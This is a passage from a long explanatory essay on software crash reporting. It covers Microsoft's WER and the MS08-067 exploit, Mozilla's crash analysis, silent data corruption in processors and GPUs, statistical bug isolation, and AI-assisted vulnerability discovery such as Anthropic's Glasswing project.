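The idea came from an attack the year before. A customer told Microsoft that somebody was exploiting an unknown flaw in the Windows component that looks up internet addresses. Lambert and others checked WER and found that the component almost never crashed. The few recent crashes were failed attacks, so Microsoft could have known about the flaw before the customer called.

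Attacks can fail for mundane reasons, such as when an attacker writes one for the English version of Windows and tries it on the Chinese version, which is slightly different internally. Lambert studied how such failures look in a crash report and began searching for them. WER was receiving more than a billion reports a month, so Lambert concentrated on the places where attacks were most likely, such as the code that Word runs when it opens a document.

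On September 25, 2008, Lambert opened a crash report about a Windows process that had already crashed many millions of times. Attackers had been exploiting a flaw in it that Microsoft had fixed two years earlier. This report also contained an attacker's code, but it used a technique Lambert had not seen in attacks on that flaw. The list of loaded components showed that the computer already had the fix, so the attacker had to be using a different flaw.

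Lambert could not find the flaw in the code and asked a colleague for help. The colleague was reluctant to take an engineer off a confirmed problem to investigate what might be nothing, but examined the report personally and found the flaw after a couple of days. It affected every version of Windows and let an attacker take control of a computer over a network without a password. It could also be used by a worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself.

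A ranking by frequency would have put this crash at the bottom, among the one-hit buckets that Glerum and colleagues treated as grouping mistakes. The crash did recur, and Lambert soon saw five more in one day. But if Microsoft had waited for a high count, it would not have acted until the worm was spreading.

Three of the people who handled the emergency describe it in LevelBlue's *10 Years On*. While engineers worked on a fix, WER detected one or two attacks a day. On October 15 it detected twelve. That was still a tiny number, but WER could detect only failed attacks, and nobody knew how many had succeeded. Microsoft moved the planned release of the fix from November to October 23, 17 days after the emergency response began.

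Microsoft later obtained logs from the attackers' server. A chart by Mador, Childs and Misner in *MS08-067* compares these logs with the crash reports. Counts from the logs reached 159, while those from crash reports never exceeded 12. The crash reports had correctly shown that something was happening, but they greatly understated its scale.

About 409 million computers installed Microsoft's 2008 fix, MS08-067, in its first week, compared with 36 million for the 2003 fix that closed the flaw used by the Blaster worm, according to Mador and colleagues. The original attacker disappeared from the crash reports on the day Microsoft released the fix.

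The fix also revealed the flaw, because anyone could compare the old and new versions of the component to see what Microsoft had changed. Microsoft knew this would happen but decided that waiting was riskier. After the release, computers without the update were more likely to be attacked than before.

The first version of the Conficker worm appeared on November 21. A more effective version, which could also spread through USB drives and weak passwords, followed at the end of December. In January, 30% of Windows computers still did not have the update, and Conficker eventually infected about ten million machines, according to Darknet Diaries.

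## Has crash reporting made software more reliable?

Crash reporting has almost certainly made software more reliable, but nobody has measured by how much. Most published results come from companies describing their own systems, and none compares similar programs with and without crash reporting. Hardware, testing and operating systems also improved over the same years, and any of these could explain why a program crashes less than it did in 1999.

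### One crash at a time

The most convincing evidence comes from individual crashes. Seo and Kim (2012), in *Predicting Recurring Crash Stacks*, counted the reports of crashes that Firefox's developers had marked as fixed. One crash produced 677 reports in version 3.6.8 and none in the next two versions, the first of which contained the fix. Better hardware is very unlikely to have eliminated one particular crash between consecutive versions.

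Fixing one bug can make a whole component much more reliable. Chen, in *Work Harder, Not Smarter*, retells the story of a programmer assigned to halve the crashes and freezes in part of a product. In the WER data, five failures made up more than 60% of the reports, and all five came from the same bug. The job took two weeks instead of the two months the reliability team had expected. Fixing the bug should have cut the failure rate by a factor of 2.5, but Chen calls this improvement "theoretical" and doesn't say how many reports came in afterwards.

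Mozilla published a measured result in 2022, in *Improving Firefox stability with this one weird trick*. Firefox's most common crash on Windows happened when the browser ran out of memory, yet many of the affected computers still had plenty free. They had run out of commit space, the total amount of memory that Windows can guarantee to programs. Guaranteed memory counts towards the limit even if a program never uses it. Mozilla's engineers suspected that graphics drivers were claiming memory they didn't need, but they couldn't change those drivers.

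Windows raises its memory limit when it is nearly reached, so the engineers made Firefox wait a moment and request the memory again. After this change shipped in Firefox 105, out-of-memory crashes of the whole browser fell by more than 70% per hour of use. Crashes of individual tabs rose, though by less. Since the 70% covers only one kind of crash, Firefox's overall crash rate must have improved by a smaller percentage. The engineers reduced these crashes without ever confirming the underlying cause.

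### Other companies' drivers

In May 2007, a company whose software runs in the Windows kernel began using WER. According to Glerum and colleagues, it dealt with its 20 most reported problems within 30 days. Within five months, its share of all kernel crashes fell from 7.6% to 3.8%.

The company's share of kernel crashes probably fell at least partly because its own software crashed less. If its crashes had stayed the same, crashes from all other causes would have had to more than double. If crashes from other causes stayed the same, the company's crashes fell by 52% and total kernel crashes by about 4%.

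Some of this improvement might have happened anyway. Windows Vista was only a few months old, and drivers written for a new system often improve in their first year. Glerum and colleagues also had hundreds of companies to choose from and presumably picked one with impressive results.

They also compared whole classes of drivers on Windows XP in March 2004, 2005 and 2006. Raw counts would have been misleading because more computers sent reports each year, so they divided each class's crashes by the number of crashes caused by hardware failures. If graphics drivers caused 200 crashes for every 100 hardware crashes one year and 150 the next, that would count as a 25% improvement.

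By this measure, every class improved each year except antivirus and storage drivers. But the method works only if hardware fails equally often every year, which Glerum and colleagues admit they can't prove. If hardware failures had become a third more common, the ratio in the example would have dropped from 200 to 150 without any change in the drivers. Microsoft also released a major update to Windows XP in August 2004, between the first two measurements.

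Glerum and colleagues could not explain the rise for storage drivers. They were less surprised by the rise for antivirus software, whose makers constantly add features and rewrite code. These makers could use the same crash reports as everyone else, but they may have been adding bugs faster than they fixed them.

### Five times as likely to be fixed

Microsoft also found that programmers working on Windows, Internet Explorer, its database software and four Office programs were 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to fix a bug reported by WER as one reported directly by a person. Even if they fixed every WER bug, they fixed at most 22% of the bugs that people reported.

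The figure is easy to misread. The original comparison was about what programmers fixed, but *The Windows Error Reporting Tool*, a later Microsoft blog post, attributes the figure to the good advice that WER gives users.

Glerum and colleagues think the reason is that a crash report records what was happening inside the program, whereas a person can only describe what appeared on the screen. That is probably part of the reason. Mozilla (2009) noted that reporting a bug takes substantial effort and requires English and technical skill.

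But the two groups of bugs also differed. People complain about things like confusing menus and features that work as intended, while few programmers would argue that a crash is intended. WER had already filtered out many one-off problems before it alerted programmers. Every Microsoft team also had to reduce its WER reports significantly before releasing a product, which gave programmers a strong reason to work on those bugs first.

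A fairer test would take crashes of similar frequency and give programmers a minidump for half of them and a user's description for the rest. Programmers would probably fix more of the crashes that came with minidumps, but perhaps not five times as many.

### Which crashes Mozilla fixed

Mozilla publishes much of its crash data, so outsiders can study it. Khomh, Chan and colleagues (2011), in *An Entropy Evaluation Approach for Triaging Field Crashes*, looked at ten test versions of Firefox 4. Mozilla was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day, and its developers opened bug reports for the crashes with the highest daily counts. Of the 1,733 bug reports linked to crashes in these versions, 961 were unfixed at the time of the study.

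Mozilla gave equal priority to two crashes with almost the same number of reports, but took 436 days to fix one and 48 days to fix the other. The crash that took longer had 17,485 reports and affected 7% of users, while the other had 17,417 reports and affected 21%. Khomh and colleagues suggest that developers had less information to help them reproduce the first crash because it affected fewer people.

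To measure how widely a crash is spread, they used its entropy:

−Σ pᵢ logₙ pᵢ

Here n is the number of users and pᵢ is the share of the crash's reports that came from user i. The entropy is 0 if one user sent every report and 1 if all users sent the same number. For example, if only three of 100 users reported a crash, and they sent 40, 60 and 100 reports, its entropy is 0.22. If all 100 users sent two reports each, it is 1.

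Khomh and colleagues then divided the crashes at the median count and the median entropy. These are the average times to fix each group:

| Reports | Spread across users | Days to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Many | Wide | 179 |
| Many | Narrow | 882 |
| Few | Wide | 353 |
| Few | Narrow | 148 |

Among widely spread crashes, developers fixed the frequent ones about twice as fast as the infrequent ones, as we would hope. Among the others, the frequent ones took six times as long as the infrequent ones. The averages leave out crashes that nobody fixed, so the last row may contain mostly crashes that were easy to fix. The fix times also include everything up to the last change to the bug report, so a late comment could add months. The crashes in the 882-day group had by far the most comments.

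Without crash counts, Mozilla would have had to rely on its staff's severity ratings. Staff had given 89.3% of these bugs one of the top three ratings ("blocker", "critical" or "major"), so the ratings did little to help developers choose between them.

### Fixes that did not work

Seo and Kim checked 79 Firefox crashes that developers had marked as fixed, and 38 of them (48%) kept occurring. On average, the second attempt at a fix came 23 days after the first. One crash had 70 reports in the version before the fix and 168 in the version that contained it. All but four of the 168 reports had the same stack trace, which did not include the function the developer had changed. A second fix, to a function in the trace, stopped the crash.

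However, that 48% probably includes some fixes that worked. Mozilla grouped crashes by the place where the program stopped, so one group could contain more than one bug. Seo and Kim's main example is a crash in strlen, a standard routine that measures the length of a piece of text. Two different Firefox functions had led to it, and developers fixed one and then, several versions later, the other. These could easily have been separate bugs, in which case the first fix worked even though users would still have seen crashes in strlen.

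Other studies suggest that faulty fixes are common, though less so. Seo and Kim cite one in which at least 15% to 24% of post-release fixes to three large operating systems were incomplete, and another in which bad fixes accounted for up to 9% of all bugs. Khomh and colleagues cite research in which bug fixes were up to twice as likely as other changes to introduce new bugs.

Crash reports at least make it easier to notice when a fix has failed. Mozilla's *Crash-Stop, an extension to help handle crashes on Bugzilla* (2018) describes a tool that shows the number of crashes in each Firefox build alongside the date of a patch. Developers can see whether the crashes stopped and decide whether to add the patch to other versions.

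### Finding bugs before users do

Programmers can also look for bugs that have not yet crashed anyone's computer. Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. Model checking systematically searches the states a program could reach for ones that should be impossible.

Microsoft's programmers fixed more than 100,000 bugs in Windows Vista that they had found with such tools. They then released test versions, and WER led them to over 5,000 more. Crash reports revealed bugs that the tools had missed, but the tools had found about 20 times as many. WER's developers call these tools the best techniques for isolating bugs because they find bugs before users are affected.

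But the number of bugs is a poor measure of how much each method helped. Static analysis may be just as likely to find a bug that causes a failure once in 5,000 years as one that causes a failure every week, while crash reports mostly lead to bugs that cause frequent failures. At the failure rates in Adams's IBM data, the bug behind a randomly chosen failure causes about 30 times as many failures, on average, as a randomly chosen bug. So fixing the 5,000 bugs could have prevented more failures than fixing the 100,000. Crash reporting's advantage shrinks as programmers remove the bugs that cause frequent failures, and static analysis had probably already removed some of those from Vista.

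### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

AI has made it much easier to find bugs before users do, at least when the bugs are security flaws. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a powerful model to find such flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself. By November 2, according to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), its models had found 37,966 possible flaws. The company had reported 5,087 of them to the software's maintainers, who had released fixes for 629, or about 12% of those reported.

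*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a lower count of fixes by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck. Garrity excluded duplicates and withdrawn entries from his count of Anthropic's public ledger, which left 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw with an available fix, even those not yet marked as fixed in the ledger. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft have quietly fixed in their own products. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its harsh tone. But on either count, most of the reported flaws had no fix. Some of the reports were very recent, so the proportion with fixes should rise.

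Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The company now sends some unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 of them by early November. Poireault writes that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity.

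Microsoft handled a similar flood of crash reports by counting them, but counting doesn't work here because most of these flaws have never caused a failure that anyone noticed. Maintainers have to rely on severity estimates instead, which have the same problem as Mozilla's labels. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Anthropic's model rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, of which attackers had exploited only two.

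Firefox's security team uses AI to write fixes as well as to find bugs, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. But when Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two models write fixes for six serious flaws, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the models seldom fixed a flaw completely without changing how the program behaved. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, much as Firefox's developers had missed some of the paths to a crash. However, the researchers chose unusually complex flaws, and newer models have since replaced both of the ones they tested.

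### What only users' computers can show

No laboratory can reproduce every combination of hardware and software that people use. In 2005, WER's data showed that companies were releasing an average of 25 new drivers and 100 revised ones every day. Soon after Microsoft introduced WER, programmers used it to find bugs more than five years old in Windows NT and Office. These bugs had caused failures too rarely for testers to track down.

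Crash reports also show which bugs matter most in practice. In *Which Crashes Should I Fix First?*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2011) found that 10 to 20 distinct crashes accounted for the large majority of reports about Firefox and Thunderbird, Mozilla's email program. An AI tool may find all the bugs behind those crashes, along with thousands of others, without showing which ones people are running into.

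The drawback of crash reporting is that people have to run into crashes before developers can learn from the reports. Kim and colleagues tried to predict the most common crashes early, because it takes time for the counts to show which ones those are. In *An Empirical Study of Crash-inducing Commits in Mozilla Firefox*, An, Khomh and Guéhéneuc (2017) looked instead for code changes that cause crashes, because methods based on crash reports only work once a program has been crashing for a while.

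## Which failures never produce a report?

A crash is one of the few failures that a computer can detect without information about the program's purpose. The processor interrupts any program that attempts an invalid operation, and the operating system starts the crash reporter.

Suppose a spreadsheet adds up a column of invoices and shows $41,000 instead of $14,000. The processor can carry out every step of the calculation, so the program keeps running, and Windows cannot detect that the total is wrong. Unless a user notices and complains, the software's maker will never hear of the bug, even if it affects more people than any crash.

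Processor designers partly decide which operations count as impossible. The shopping program that divides by the number of items in an empty basket would crash on an Intel processor, which treats dividing a whole number by zero as an error. An ARM processor, the kind in most phones, returns zero and continues, unless the programming language adds its own check. Without that check, the customer would see an average price of zero, and nobody would get a report.

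### Core 59

Nobody knows how many wrong results bugs like these produce. The best figures on silent failures are for faulty processors, because engineers can repeat a calculation on a working processor and compare the answers.

Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes how files disappeared from a database in the company's data centres. The company stored files in compressed form and decompressed them on request, after checking that each file's size was greater than zero. One computer sometimes calculated a size of zero for a file that wasn't empty, so the software skipped the file and carried on. The problem became apparent only when another application couldn't find its data.

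*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, Facebook's research paper on the case, which *Unreliability At Scale* (2021) quotes at length, reports that the faulty computer's own logs showed nothing unusual. Engineers traced the mistakes to core 59, one of the processor's many calculating units. When it calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 and dropped the decimals, it got 0 instead of 156, though it correctly got 142 for 1.1 to the power of 52. Other wrong answers were more believable, such as 32,809 instead of 26,854. To isolate the instructions responsible, the engineers had to cut a test program from 430,000 lines to 60.

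A large data-analysis system at Google started giving wrong answers after engineers changed a basic software library. The change was correct, but it made computers use certain rare instructions more often, and on a few machines those instructions didn't work properly. Govindaraju (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, calls such faulty processor cores "mercurial" and explains that most system software relies on processors being "fail-stop", meaning that they either work correctly or stop.

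One of Google's mercurial cores encrypted data incorrectly but made the matching mistake when it decrypted the data. A test that encrypted and decrypted a file on that core would have returned the original file, but decrypting the file on any other core produced gibberish.

### One chip in a thousand

In 2021 Google disclosed only that it had found "a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines". *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres are defective despite passing the manufacturer's tests, while the industry expects 500 at most. About 1,000 per million chips silently produce wrong results. Meta (2025) also puts the rate of silent corruption at about one in a thousand devices.

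These figures count faulty chips rather than the failures they cause. In *Veritas*, Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025) pointed out that no public data showed how many program runs such chips corrupt. Mitra and colleagues came closer to measuring this by running many tests on processors they already knew were faulty. The median processor gave a wrong answer about once every 51 days of continuous checking. It remains unclear how often these processors corrupt ordinary work, because that depends on which instructions people's programs use.

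The count of faulty chips is also a minimum, because a chip enters it only after someone has caught it making a mistake. For one widely used type of server, Mitra and colleagues show how Google found the machines with defective chips, whether or not the defects were silent:

| Method | Share of defective machines found |
|---|---|
| Tests before the machine started work | 12% |
| Tests after it started work | 29% |
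| Crashes and other suspicious events | 49% |
| Checks built into important services | 10% |

Crashes helped find faulty cores because a core that gets sums wrong will sometimes get a memory address wrong too. Google looks for machines that have had at least five kernel crashes in 30 days, with at least 80% of them on the same core and in at least three different functions. An ordinary bug, by contrast, tends to crash the same function on any core. Further tests showed that over 70% of the cores this rule picked out were silently corrupting data. The rule can't find a core whose mistakes never cause a crash.

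Newer data from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cover GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI models. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 GPUs that had silently corrupted data. Tests before the GPUs went into service had caught only a quarter of the cases, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the faulty GPUs.

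In one case, engineers started the same training run ten times from the same saved point. Six of the runs had sudden jumps in the model's error at different moments, while others went normally. A mistake in the code would usually have caused a jump at the same point each time. Zheng and colleagues write that engineers usually suspect the software first and often lose days or weeks before considering the hardware. Even these 23 chips were probably among the easier ones to notice, since a GPU that slightly worsened a model without causing a jump or a crash would have been much harder to find.

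### When the reporter fails too

Some crashes go unreported because they disable the software that should report them. For example, a program can make so many nested function calls that it fills its stack, the memory that keeps track of them. The Windows code that handles the crash may need space on the same full stack. Microsoft rewrote this part of Windows so that the system starts a separate program, werfault.exe, if the normal procedure fails. Glerum and colleagues list this among the changes that WER prompted.

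Windows can report a crash of the whole computer only after the next restart, so a computer that never restarts never sends a report. There is also no report if the power fails or the disk breaks before Windows can save anything. Crash counts therefore probably understate the failures that do the most damage to a computer.

A reporter can also break while the program it watches keeps running, as Breakpad did on the Mac in 2014.

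### Users who say no

Users sent an estimated 40% to 50% of the reports their computers could have submitted on Windows XP, and 70% to 80% on Vista. Glerum and colleagues based these estimates on more than 100,000 computers running extra monitoring software. They credit much of the rise to a new option that let users agree once to all future reports, which almost doubled the rate of consent.

Both percentages are shares of the failures that Windows detected. Windows does not detect a wrong total in a spreadsheet, so that failure is missing from both the reports and the denominator Microsoft used.

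The change in consent makes it risky to judge reliability by the number of reports. If Vista had failed as often as XP, Microsoft would have received 40% to 100% more reports. Vista also reported kinds of failure that XP did not, such as failed installations and memory leaks. Between January 2003 and January 2009, the number of reports grew 30-fold while the number of computers connecting to Microsoft's update service grew 13-fold, so reports per computer more than doubled. Glerum and colleagues write that the average user experienced fewer errors over the same period.

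Refusals do less harm to the ranking of bugs if they are unrelated to which bug caused the crash. If half of all users refuse, every bucket is half as big as it should be, but the order stays the same. The ranking becomes skewed when people who refuse also use the software differently. For example, one bug might crash a photo program for 1,000 home users, 800 of whom send a report, while another crashes Word for 1,000 lawyers, whose firms allow only 100 reports to be sent. The first bug would look eight times as common as the second.

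Microsoft found that nearly 5% of crash reports during the public trial of a major Windows XP update came from computers with overclocked processors, which their owners had set to run faster than the manufacturer intended. After the release, the share fell to about 1%. People who volunteer to test unfinished software evidently treat their computers differently from other people, so a ranking based on their crashes would give too much weight to enthusiasts' problems.

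### 27,000 reports from one computer

Although refusals make a problem look smaller than it is, repeated crashes can have the opposite effect. In 2007, Renos repeatedly crashed the Windows desktop, and reports peaked at almost 1.2 million a day. According to Glerum and colleagues, they came from a relatively small number of computers, one of which sent 27,000 reports. If each infected computer had sent 1,000 reports a day, 1,200 computers would have been enough to produce the peak.

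The same count also missed some victims. The reports came from computers with automatic reporting switched on, presumably because it is hard to answer a permission request when the desktop keeps disappearing. Those computers could send reports because Renos left Windows working well enough to connect to the internet. A slightly more destructive program could have ruined more computers and produced no reports.

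The count was still a good guide to whether the fix worked. On February 27 Microsoft released an update that let its security software recognise Renos, and daily reports fell below 100,000 within three days. Counting devices, as Apple does when it ranks crashes for developers, is a better way to estimate how many people have a problem.

### Giving a wrong result an alarm

Programmers can make some silent failures produce reports. The most direct way is an assert, a check that a stated condition is true. In the spreadsheet, for example, an assert could check that adding up a column from top to bottom gives the same total as adding it from bottom to top, apart from tiny rounding differences. If the check fails, the assert can stop the program before it saves the wrong total, although the user might lose some work. WER also accepts reports from "ship asserts", which let the program keep running.

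Slowness produces a report only if a programmer has set a time limit. Without a limit of, say, 30 seconds, a document that takes ten minutes to open counts as a success.

Computers usually detect errors in stored data with a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents of a file or a block of data. The computer recalculates the checksum when it reads the data, and a different result means that something has changed. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a study, done for the storage company NetApp, that found more than 400,000 mismatches on 1.53 million disk drives over 41 months. The system found about 30,000 of them only because it routinely reread its disks to check for errors. But a checksum can only show that data has changed since the checksum was calculated. If the spreadsheet saves an incorrect total of $41,000, the checksum will match and the computer will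 report no error.

Windows Vista could report corrupted memory even when nothing had crashed. While the processor is idle, Windows fills unused blocks of memory, called pages, with zeros, so a page that contains anything else has been corrupted. Vista checked one of every 16 such pages it handed out and created a report if any zero had become a one. The program receiving the page might never have been affected, but the reports led Microsoft to a brand of laptop that corrupted memory when it woke from sleep, and to a device that could handle only 31-bit memory addresses. Such a device can reach only the first two gigabytes of memory, so data meant for a higher address can end up in the wrong place.

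Engineers test processors by giving them problems whose answers they already know. Meta (2022) compared two ways of doing this. In one, machines ran tests lasting minutes whenever they were out of service for maintenance, about every 180 days. In the other, they ran tests lasting a fraction of a second alongside normal work. The short tests found about 70% of the faulty processors within 15 days, while the long tests took about six months to find the same ones. Another 23% turned up only in the long tests and 7% only in the short ones.

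Another approach is to modify ordinary programs so that they repeat individual instructions and compare the results, as Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) did in *ITHICA*. This can expose a faulty core because the faults that escape manufacturers' tests often depend on what else the processor is doing at that moment, so the core may not make the same mistake both times. The researchers tried the method on more than 3,000 Google servers that were suspect or known to be faulty. It detected 39% more defective machines than the checks already built into the same programs.

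Continuous checking takes computing power away from other work. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that Orthrus, their system for repeating selected operations on a different core, slows programs by 2% to 6%. With one core doing the checking, it caught 87% of the errors they deliberately introduced, and with four it caught 96%. Some programmers already consider this kind of slowdown worthwhile. In a post republished by API Evangelist, a developer of the database RocksDB describes using a growing share of processor time for checks that would be unnecessary if processors always calculated correctly.

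The check that takes the least computation is to look for results that cannot be right, but it misses nearly all silent corruptions. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated faults in a GPU's circuits while it ran 63 small programs. Only about 1% of the silent corruptions produced infinity or "not a number" (NaN), and the rest produced ordinary-looking numbers.

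None of the comparisons between processors would reveal a bug in the spreadsheet's own code, because every healthy processor would follow the same faulty instructions and produce the same result, $41,000.

### Why the Macintosh seemed more reliable

Detecting more faults can make a product look less reliable. In the 1990s, Windows had early forms of memory protection, which stopped a faulty program from overwriting another program's memory, and the Macintosh was well behind in this. Sinofsky writes in Hardcore Software that this made the Macintosh seem more reliable, because a program that would have crashed quickly on Windows could keep running and damage other programs for quite some time before the Macintosh stopped.

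Suppose the same 100 mistakes happen on a Windows computer and a Macintosh. Windows detects 80 of them immediately and crashes each time. The Macintosh crashes 40 times, and the other 60 mistakes damage documents or do nothing that anyone notices. A magazine that counted crashes would recommend the Macintosh, and a user who later opened a damaged document might blame the disk.

Sinofsky gives no figures and was a Microsoft manager writing about a competitor, so this is weak evidence that the Macintosh was less reliable. The mechanism is sound, though, and Google has to allow for it when comparing chips. Two of its platforms from the same generation had 345 and 1,857 silently faulty chips per million. The first may be better made, but Mitra and colleagues warn that some platforms' low figures may reflect less thorough tests.

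Better alarms are still worth having, but somebody has to define in advance what counts as wrong for each one. Intel's engineers did this for division by zero, and Microsoft's did it for a page that should contain only zeros. The spreadsheet's programmer can do it for a total that doesn't match the cells in its formula. But if the user accidentally leaves the last invoice out of the formula, the total will still match those cells, and only someone who knows which invoices belong in the column can tell that it is wrong.

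## When does a crash report point to the wrong cause?

The cause of a crash may be in a function that finished long before, in another company's software or in a faulty memory chip.

### A crash long after the mistake

The free calculator program bc had a bug of this kind. bc stores variables and arrays (numbered lists of values) in two separate areas of memory and enlarges either area when it fills up. A programmer had apparently copied the code that enlarges the variable storage, changed the names to suit arrays, and missed one. bc therefore reserved the right amount of space for arrays but set as many places to zero as there were for variables. With room for 20 arrays and 50 variables, it would write 30 zeros past the end of the array storage, overwriting whatever was there.

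Nothing visible happens at that moment, because the program is allowed to write to that memory. bc crashes later, when another function tries to use the data that the zeros replaced. By then the faulty function has returned and left the stack, so an algorithm that selects a function from the stack trace, as WER's does, necessarily selects the wrong one. The overwritten data can also vary from run to run, so a single bug may cause crashes in many places and produce reports in many buckets.

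Liblit, Naik and colleagues studied bc and four other programs in *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation* (2005). The stack trace helped to find the bug in about half of the cases, but contained essentially no information about the cause in the rest.

### 96% of the crashing computers

Microsoft once received many reports of crashes in the part of Windows that records system events. The crashes involved invalid memory addresses, and the stack traces pointed to Microsoft's own code. But according to Glerum and colleagues, the lists of loaded components showed that 96% of the crashing computers were running the same driver from another company.

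The 96% figure means little without a base rate. If 90% of all computers had the driver, finding it on 96% of the crashing ones would hardly be suspicious. Glerum and colleagues say only that the driver's usual share, estimated from all other error reports, was well below 96%. If it were 12%, the driver would be 96 ÷ 12 = 8 times as common among these crashes as elsewhere.

The difference in risk would be much larger than eightfold. Here are the same percentages for an imaginary million computers, 1,000 of which crash in this way:

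| | Computers | Crashes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the driver | 120,000 | 960 | 1 in 125 |
| Without the driver | 880,000 | 40 | 1 in 22,000 |

A computer with the driver would be 176 times as likely to crash. Microsoft contacted the driver's maker, which eventually found the bug in its own code. Similar comparisons exposed bugs that appeared only when components from several companies were present together, and in one case a particular model of hard disk.

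*Correlating crashes with binary extensions or plugins* (2009) describes a script that looks for libraries loaded unusually often in a particular Firefox crash. One crash occurred 97 times in a sample of 7,100. A library called FFComm.dll was loaded in 65% of those 97 crashes but in only 2% of the whole sample, a ratio of about 29. Two other libraries had almost the same figures, so the comparison cannot show which of the three, if any, was responsible. With so many libraries and crashes to compare, some high ratios will also occur by chance.

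Crashes can be correlated with something that doesn't cause them. Some Firefox crashes happened mostly on computers with a single processor core, and users' comments suggested that these computers were running out of memory. The crashes were probably correlated with the number of cores only because old computers tend to have few cores and little memory.

### Comparing good runs with bad ones

The driver comparison only works if the crash report lists the culprit. Liblit and colleagues applied the same idea to conditions inside a program. Their tool adds a huge number of small checks, such as which branch of an "if" the program took, whether a function returned a negative number, or whether one variable was larger than another. Making every check every time would slow the program down, so the tool skips most of them at random, up to 99 in 100. At the end of each run, it records which conditions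 were true when checked and whether the run failed.

Imagine that Word contains these three steps, which cause Ruth's footnote crash:

1. Check whether the table is missing.
2. If it is, set its width to zero.
3. Then try to read the missing table, and crash.

In 1,000 runs that reach the first step, the table is missing in 50, and all 50 crash. Another 19 crash because of other bugs. For each condition, Liblit and colleagues calculate three numbers. *Failure* is the share of runs that failed among those in which the condition was true. *Context* is the share that failed among all runs in which the tool checked the condition, whether or not it was true. *Increase* is Failure minus Context.

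| Condition | Failure | Context | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The table is missing | 50/50 = 1.00 | 69/1,000 = 0.07 | 0.93 |
| The width is zero | 50/50 = 1.00 | 50/50 = 1.00 | 0 |

Every run in which the width is zero crashes, so the width looks just as suspicious as the missing table if we consider only Failure. But only runs that are already bound to crash reach the second step, so the width makes no difference. Its Increase is zero, and the tool discards it.

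Some of the remaining conditions are too broad. For example, a long list of command options predicts crashes in many programs because unusual options lead to rarely used code, but it predicts many different bugs and so doesn't help find a particular one. Other conditions predict failure perfectly but are true in only a few runs. The tool therefore ranks conditions by a score that is high only if both the Increase and the number of failed runs in which the condition was true are high. It then removes all the runs in which the top condition was true, as if somebody had fixed that bug, and ranks the remaining conditions again. This keeps one common bug from filling the list.

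For the music player Rhythmbox, the tool reduced 857,384 conditions to 15. These led the researchers to two serious, previously unknown bugs, although each took several hours to track down.

They also planted nine bugs in Moss, a program that detects plagiarism in software, and the tool found good predictors for seven. The other two never caused a failure by themselves in the test. One of the seven made Moss give wrong output without crashing, which the researchers detected by comparing its output with a correct version's. The method can also trace silent failures, then, but only if researchers have another way to tell which runs went wrong.

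Each bug required 10 to 40 failed runs in which the tool recorded the telltale condition. If a bug causes a failure once in a million runs, collecting 20 such failed runs would take at least 20 million runs in total. A popular program could reach that number in a day, but one with a few hundred users might never reach it. The researchers used randomly generated inputs, so their test didn't measure how well the method works with the more varied habits of real users.

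### When the memory is at fault

A crash report can point to a software bug when the hardware is at fault. Nightingale, Douceur and Orgovan (2011), in *Cycles, Cells and Platters*, used WER's data to study about 950,000 consumer PCs over eight months in 2008. Most hardware faults produce crash reports that look exactly like those from software bugs, so they counted only crashes in which the processor reported an internal error, a single bit of the Windows kernel's code had changed in memory, or the disk failed to deliver data that Windows needed to continue. These crashes almost certainly came from hardware.

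The changed bit is the least obvious of these, since a bug might also overwrite memory. But Windows prevents software from changing most of its kernel code. A faulty device could still write a stray byte there. Of a byte's 255 possible wrong values, eight differ from the correct one by one bit and 247 by more. The researchers calculated that random stray bytes should therefore cause about 31 larger errors for every single-bit error. They found more than six single-bit errors for every larger one, so stray bytes can explain very few of the single-bit errors.

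The table shows the chance of each kind of crash for computers that had run for at least 30 days in total:

| Cause | First crash | Second crash, after one | Third crash, after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 1 in 190 | 1 in 2.9 | 1 in 1.7 |
| Memory | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 2.0 |
| Disk | 1 in 270 | 1 in 3.5 | 1 in 1.7 |

The memory figures cover only the part of memory that holds kernel code, about 1.5% of the total, so the true rate of faulty memory must be higher than the measured rate.

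A computer that has crashed once because of its hardware is far more likely than others to do so again. Among the computers whose repeated memory errors the researchers could locate, 79% had the same bit flip at the same address at least twice. This points to a defective chip rather than stray radiation, which would hit different places each time.

Owners can also cause the trouble. Overclocking raised the chance of a first processor crash from 1 in 400 to 1 in 21 for one manufacturer's chips, and from 1 in 390 to 1 in 86 for another's. (These figures are for computers that had run for at least five days.)

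Nightingale and colleagues could not say what share of all crashes came from hardware, because they had deliberately left out every ambiguous case.

### One Firefox crash in twenty

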